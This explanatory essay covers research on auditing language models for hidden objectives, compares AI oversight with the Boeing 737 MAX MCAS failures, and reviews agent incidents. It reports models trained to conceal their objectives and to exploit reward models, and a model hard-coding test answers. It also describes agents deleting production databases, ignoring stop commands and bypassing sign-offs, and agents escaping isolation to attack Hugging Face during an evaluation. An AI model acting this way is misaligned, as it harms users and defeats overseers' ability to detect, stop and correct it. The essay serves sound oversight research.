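Pilots practise rare problems in a simulator, where the instructor causes the fault and so knows whether the pilot has diagnosed it correctly. An auditing game gives people who investigate AI models similar practice. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran with four teams of researchers.

Marks and colleagues first had to create a model whose objective they knew. They invented 52 faults in reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training. One invented fault was that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 faults, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five.

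The only thing these behaviours had in common was that reward models supposedly approved of them. The researchers therefore concluded that the model's objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The model readily admitted this at first, so they trained it to conceal the reason for its behaviour.

The four teams did not know how the model had been made. They had different levels of access to it, and three could also examine a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

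The teams started by chatting with the model and collecting its oddities. Some asked it to rate its own character, and it scored itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Others wrote the start of its answer themselves, as private notes about what to leave out, and the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models. The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the faults. A team could then read the full list or ask the model for all the information it could give about the faults.

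On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a model's activations into features, which people interpret by looking at the texts that activate them. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated. The researchers later found that searching the training data for text similar to the same sentence worked equally well, although the autoencoder had seemed to extract knowledge that the model would not state.

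The autoencoder did have an advantage when an auditor started from a strange omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar text produced only more recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' faults. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they caused the model to include chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Real training data also may not include a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

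Unlike pilots, who can repeat a simulator session, auditors can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could start afresh each time. Under realistic conditions, a single agent solved this game in 13% of attempts and often stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents might do worse on a model that was new to their developers, who had used this game to improve them.

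### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One game can't show which methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either on examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour or on those examples plus examples of confessions, which were penalised. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

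An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
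| A helper model writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, and they worked only with the helper. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it succeeded about as often as it did with chat alone. The agent often ignored the tools it had, and it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

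Some tools made the agent worse. Altering a model's activations often produced false confessions, and the agent wasted time following them up. In other runs, the agent had good evidence but could not interpret it. For example, when one model hard-coded the expected test answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

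Tools that read the model's internals helped with some behaviours. The agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and were not penalised for confessing, compared with 22.2% on models that learned from demonstrations and were penalised. For this hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse.

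### Objectives that nobody planted

In all of these exercises, the trainers know what the auditors should find. The auditors' skill may not carry over to a real audit, where they are looking for an objective that nobody planted.

In *AuditBench*, the same 14 behaviours became much harder to find when the researchers planted them differently, and tools that had worked well on the easy models were nearly useless on the hard ones. If skill does not carry over between two ways of planting the same behaviour, it may not carry over to behaviour with an entirely different origin. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which will most resemble future systems. They also note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, whereas behaviour that emerges from the whole of training may leave more scattered traces.

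A model may need something like a description of its objective before it can confess to it. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned from documents confessed more readily than those that had learned from demonstrations. An unplanned objective that arises because it earned reward is probably closer to the second case, since no document describes it. So it may be hard to find even without training against confession, which caused most of the difficulty in these games.

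Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses, so the results don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. Llama also had quirks before the researchers planted anything. An agent that discovered one of these would have received no credit, even though finding such quirks is the purpose of a real audit.

The best evidence that the skill carries over to behaviours nobody planted comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude 4. An agent that had found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in test models also found unplanted ones in Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which conversations tended to settle. This is encouraging, but anyone reading a transcript could see such a tendency. These discoveries also don't show how much the agent missed in Claude 4, whereas in the test models Anthropic could count the three planted behaviours the agent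 failed to find.

That missing number determines how much a clean audit is worth. Take the coding agent with a 10% chance of being directed at passing tests. If an audit would detect that objective with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm, then after an audit that finds nothing

probability of the bad objective = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9).

The probability falls from 10% to 4.5% if *d* is 58%, the rate for the best tool in *AuditBench*, but only to 8.0% if *d* is 22%, the average for the hardest models. Nobody has measured *d* for unplanned objectives, so the developer can't tell how much the result should reassure them.

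Exercises could come closer to real audits if the trainers did not know the model's objective either. They might reward a model for passing faulty tests, then hand it to auditors without first determining what it learned. To check the auditors' work without a known answer, the trainers could ask them to predict what the model will do on a set of new tasks, then run it on those tasks. Auditors who are wrong about the objective could still predict correctly, because different objectives often lead to the same action.

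## Acting on awareness: taking over, limiting authority and undoing

An auditor who correctly predicts that an agent will do something harmful still needs a way to prevent it. The crews at Bangalore and Nagoya learned which mode they were in but could not save their aircraft. Awareness protects operators only if they also have the time and power to act, which is the last of the five conditions. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when operators lack that time and power. Engineers then fixed the aircraft partly by informing pilots and partly by limiting what the automated system could do.

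### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they made the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control software. According to the FAA's (2020) review, MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, exceeded a threshold, MCAS pivoted the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down, which made the column feel heavier to a pilot pulling back on it.

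One MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, which takes about nine seconds. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. If that sensor wrongly kept reporting a high angle, the pilot's natural response was to counter the nose-down trim with the electric switch on the control wheel. This made things worse, because releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each activation moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position.

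Suppose a pilot trimmed back 1 degree after each 2.5-degree activation and then released the switch. Each cycle would leave the stabilizer 1.5 degrees further nose-down, and four cycles would leave it 6 degrees out of trim. The elevators would eventually be unable to hold the nose up. At Nagoya, the autopilot had overpowered the elevators in the same way, but by trimming the stabilizer nose-up.

### Information before and after the first crash

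Airlines had not told their pilots about MCAS because Boeing had not put it in the manual. Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, found in their final report that the manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", as quoted in the Phnom Penh Post. Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to show the message AOA DISAGREE when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

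One Lion Air crew coped without any of this information. When the stabilizer began to move by itself, they followed the checklist for a runaway stabilizer and switched off its motor, which also disabled MCAS. They then flew on to their destination. The FAA concluded from this flight that an average crew with no prior awareness could handle the fault. But the aircraft's log did not mention that the crew had used the checklist, and neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it. BAAA, an archive of air accidents, lists the omission from the log among the causes of the later crash.

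That next crew took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 as Lion Air Flight 610. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes later, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), and all 189 people aboard died. The investigators found that the pilots could not manage the repeated activations, the many alerts and the calls from air traffic control at once. They also cited weaknesses in the pilots' flying and communication that had already appeared in their training. Boeing had assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

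Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The order gave pilots new information but did not change the software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Dekker and Woods (2024) argue in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* that the revised procedure could not have saved that flight. It told pilots to move the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel, but at the aircraft's speed the force of the air on the tail was too great. The only other option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. The FAA later required tests of the force needed to turn the wheel and accepted that the wheel met the rules up to the maximum operating speed. Both accounts could be right if the aircraft was flying faster than that maximum.

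The crash shows that warning pilots was not enough while MCAS could still overpower them, though one crash is not enough to tell how many others the revised procedure might have prevented.

### What the repair changed

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 with the following changes.

| Change | Type | What engineers had to know |
|---|---|---|
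| MCAS compares both sensors and ignores readings that differ by more than 5.5 degrees | Restrains | How much two working sensors normally differ |
| MCAS activates only once per high-angle event, and the trim switch no longer resets it | Restrains | How much movement MCAS needs to do its job |
| MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator to control the nose | Restrains | How the aircraft responds to its elevators |
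| A monitor detects and shuts down erroneous stabilizer commands from the flight computers | Restrains | Which commands are erroneous |
| When the angle falls, MCAS removes its own input and keeps the pilot's | Undoes | Where the pilot last set the trim |
| AOA DISAGREE works on every aircraft | Informs | How much two working sensors normally differ |
| Eight new or revised procedures, with extra training | Informs | How the system behaves and how to stop it |

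In the earlier example, the pilot would now face a single activation and end up 1.5 degrees out of trim instead of 6. The FAA wanted to ensure that after any foreseeable stabilizer failure, safe flight would not depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Only the changes that restrain MCAS can achieve this, because a message or a training course still requires a pilot to act in time.

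Some of the restraints depend on the intended objective. Engineers could limit MCAS to one activation because they knew it was meant to make the column heavier and how much stabilizer movement that took. The limit that preserves elevator control depends on the aircraft instead, so it would be just as useful if a function moved the stabilizer for some other purpose.

Both kinds of limit could work for AI agents because neither requires knowing an agent's true objective when it differs from the intended one. A developer who assigns an agent to fix a bug knows which folders the job requires and can block access to the rest. The developer can also forbid every agent to delete backups, whatever its job.

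A limit on an AI agent has to cover every action that could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, because the agent may try another route to the same result. Some of the customer-service agents did this when safeguards blocked them. The problem did not arise with MCAS, which had no other way to lower the nose once engineers had limited it and would not have searched for one.

### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

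MCAS did the right thing for an aircraft whose nose was too high, but it was acting on a false reading. Dekker and Woods call such systems literal-minded, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about the danger of literal-mindedness in 1950. Dekker and Woods consider these systems most dangerous when they are also "strong, silent, difficult to direct". A strong system has the authority to act by itself. A silent one gives people little indication of how it is configured or what it will do next. A system is difficult to direct if people cannot easily change what it is doing without taking over completely.

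Dekker and Woods argue that treating each accident as a separate design error leaves the general risk in place, because some other false input will eventually mislead some other powerful system. This is their objection to the answer many engineers would give, that Boeing simply should have used two sensors. They want designers to plan from the start how people and automated systems will coordinate, and to let people redirect the automation before they have to fly by hand. A better display would show more of what the automation is doing, but would not make it easier to direct.

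Woods's slides summarised an analysis of eighteen aviation events by Rayo and colleagues (2025), whose other findings support much of this. Automation can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to recover. Crews may not know which system has authority over which part of the aircraft, because configuration changes can be hidden or poorly announced. The available cues can be too ambiguous to identify the cause, and crews can miss important alerts when there are too many. Misbehaving automation can also speed up events, leaving the crew less time when diagnosis is already harder. Control then tends to return to the pilots late and abruptly.

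The same analysis shows that automated protections against failure can themselves fail, and that a false alert from one can prompt a crew to do the wrong thing. Two safeguards that look independent may share a hidden dependency, so that one fault defeats both. The findings don't show how often these problems occur, but they suggest that engineers have to test a restraint as carefully as the system it restrains.

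Coordination is even harder if an AI agent's objective is unknown. A pilot can assume that an autopilot will follow a valid command, but an agent with a concealed objective might acknowledge an instruction and then ignore it, or cooperate only while doing so serves that objective. Better coordination would still help with agents that misunderstand people, but a stop command should work even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

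### Understanding and control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. To intervene, a person needs both enough understanding to recognise that action is required and enough control to carry it out. The Lion Air crew that crashed had the switches to disable MCAS but did not understand what was happening. According to Dekker and Woods, the Ethiopian crew's main problem was that their controls were too weak.

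Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They also distinguish real-time intervention from slower kinds, in which developers retrain or redesign a system and compliance staff enforce the rules. The grounding of the 737 MAX was a slower intervention, which protected later passengers but came too late for anyone aboard the two flights that crashed. Gaube and colleagues' framework helps an organisation see which powers are missing, but it doesn't establish how well any particular arrangement works.

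They require some understanding, but not necessarily of the system's objective, just as the employee could refuse to delete the backups without knowing why the agent proposed deleting them.

### What people could stop or undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 incidents from two public databases in which an AI agent failed the people using or encountering it. In 453, a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and people delegated, approved or watched. The paper sorts the incidents into twelve types of failure, based on what the sources reported rather than on guesses about intentions. All twelve types occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. The cases below come from the 242 agent-led incidents.

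| What people lacked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Time | A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| A working stop command | An OpenClaw agent kept deleting a woman's emails while she repeatedly told it to stop |
| An independent approval | Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a service offline for about 13 hours |
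| A way to reverse the action | Google's Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin |

The woman whose emails were deleted, an alignment director at Meta, presumably knew more about AI systems than most users, and she could see exactly what the agent was doing. But the stop commands she sent from her phone had no effect, so she had to get to her computer and end the process there. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A stop button that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox might have helped her, but a better display would not have.

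Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the underlying model. The cases make this convincing, since a recycle bin turns a disastrous deletion into a nuisance. However, the researchers did not run the same model on the same task with different deployments, so they cannot measure how much each factor contributes.

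The databases also contain only reported incidents, so the researchers draw no conclusions about how common each failure is. Their search missed some relevant incidents. They found 23 in a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records they had initially passed over, which suggests about 230 in total. All 23 fitted the existing twelve types.

Many products offer no control between letting an agent run and switching it off. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so another way, such as through a second device or an administrator. Rules typed into the prompt were unreliable. For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction not to change anything.

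People can undo an action only if the system has saved in advance what they need to reverse it. The company whose agent deleted 240 GB of backups to free space on a server could set its software to keep deleted files for 30 days in a place the agent cannot reach. An employee who noticed the loss after two weeks could then restore the backups without knowing why the agent had deleted them.

If the holding area keeps deleted files on the same disk, the disk stays 95% full for a month and the agent has not done its job. An agent whose goal is to free space would then have a reason to empty the holding area too, so only a person should be able to do that. A holding area also doesn't help once information has left the company. In another of the incidents, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after a request that looked like routine administration. The firm needed an approval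 step before the export, because nobody could get the records back afterwards.

### Developers who stop and restart

Software developers often have better controls than other users but seldom use them while an agent is working. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. The developers rarely watched an agent in real time, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Some noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

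Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable. One developer reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again because giving it the right information did not get it back on track. Even a successful correction could create more work, because the agent might also change other parts of the code and the developer would have to review everything again.

The developers exercised much of their control before the agent started. They divided work into small pieces that they could test separately, and some listed files that the agent must never delete or ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for experiments. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers may have felt little need to watch the agent because its tasks were small. Stopping and restarting is a reasonable way to take over when the agent has only written code that nobody is using yet, but it would be a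 poor way to handle an agent that sends payments.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and agents have changed a lot since then. The study is therefore better evidence of which difficulties developers face than of how common those difficulties are now. Less experienced users probably have more trouble.

Practice with an agent may not prepare people to take over from it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents weakens the skills and attention that overseers need. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators become less prepared to intervene as the machine does more.

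Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important decisions, rotating overseers before they tire, and having them regularly practice the underlying work. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other uses of automation and AI, so it does not show how well these measures work for people supervising agents. If they are right about the decline, a company should expect its overseers to respond more slowly after months of uneventful use. That strengthens the case for the FAA's principle that safety should not depend on a quick response.

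### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had likely carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

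The victim made the attack public four days before the agents' operator identified the agents. In aviation, too, controllers often notice a course deviation before the pilots do. OpenAI's containment came a week after the attack had ended, too late to stop it, though it could help prevent another.

An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents had left plenty of evidence, but a supervisor would have struggled to use it in time, because one person would need about 194 hours to look through 70,000 items at ten seconds each.

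METR thought the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys. This caution is warranted because the two aims could lead to many of the same actions, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove it. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so a single motive may not describe the whole group.

Some responses depend on identifying the motive correctly. Better protection for the answer keys would remove the reason for an attack only if the agents wanted the keys. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they would still have reason to look elsewhere for information. Effective isolation would prevent the attack in either case, but these agents were already supposed to be isolated, so OpenAI also needed a way to detect that the isolation had failed.

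Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. A company can pause training without knowing why its agents attacked anyone. To decide when to resume, it needs some reason to expect that they will not attack again, either because it has found and removed the cause or because tests have shown that the new limits hold.
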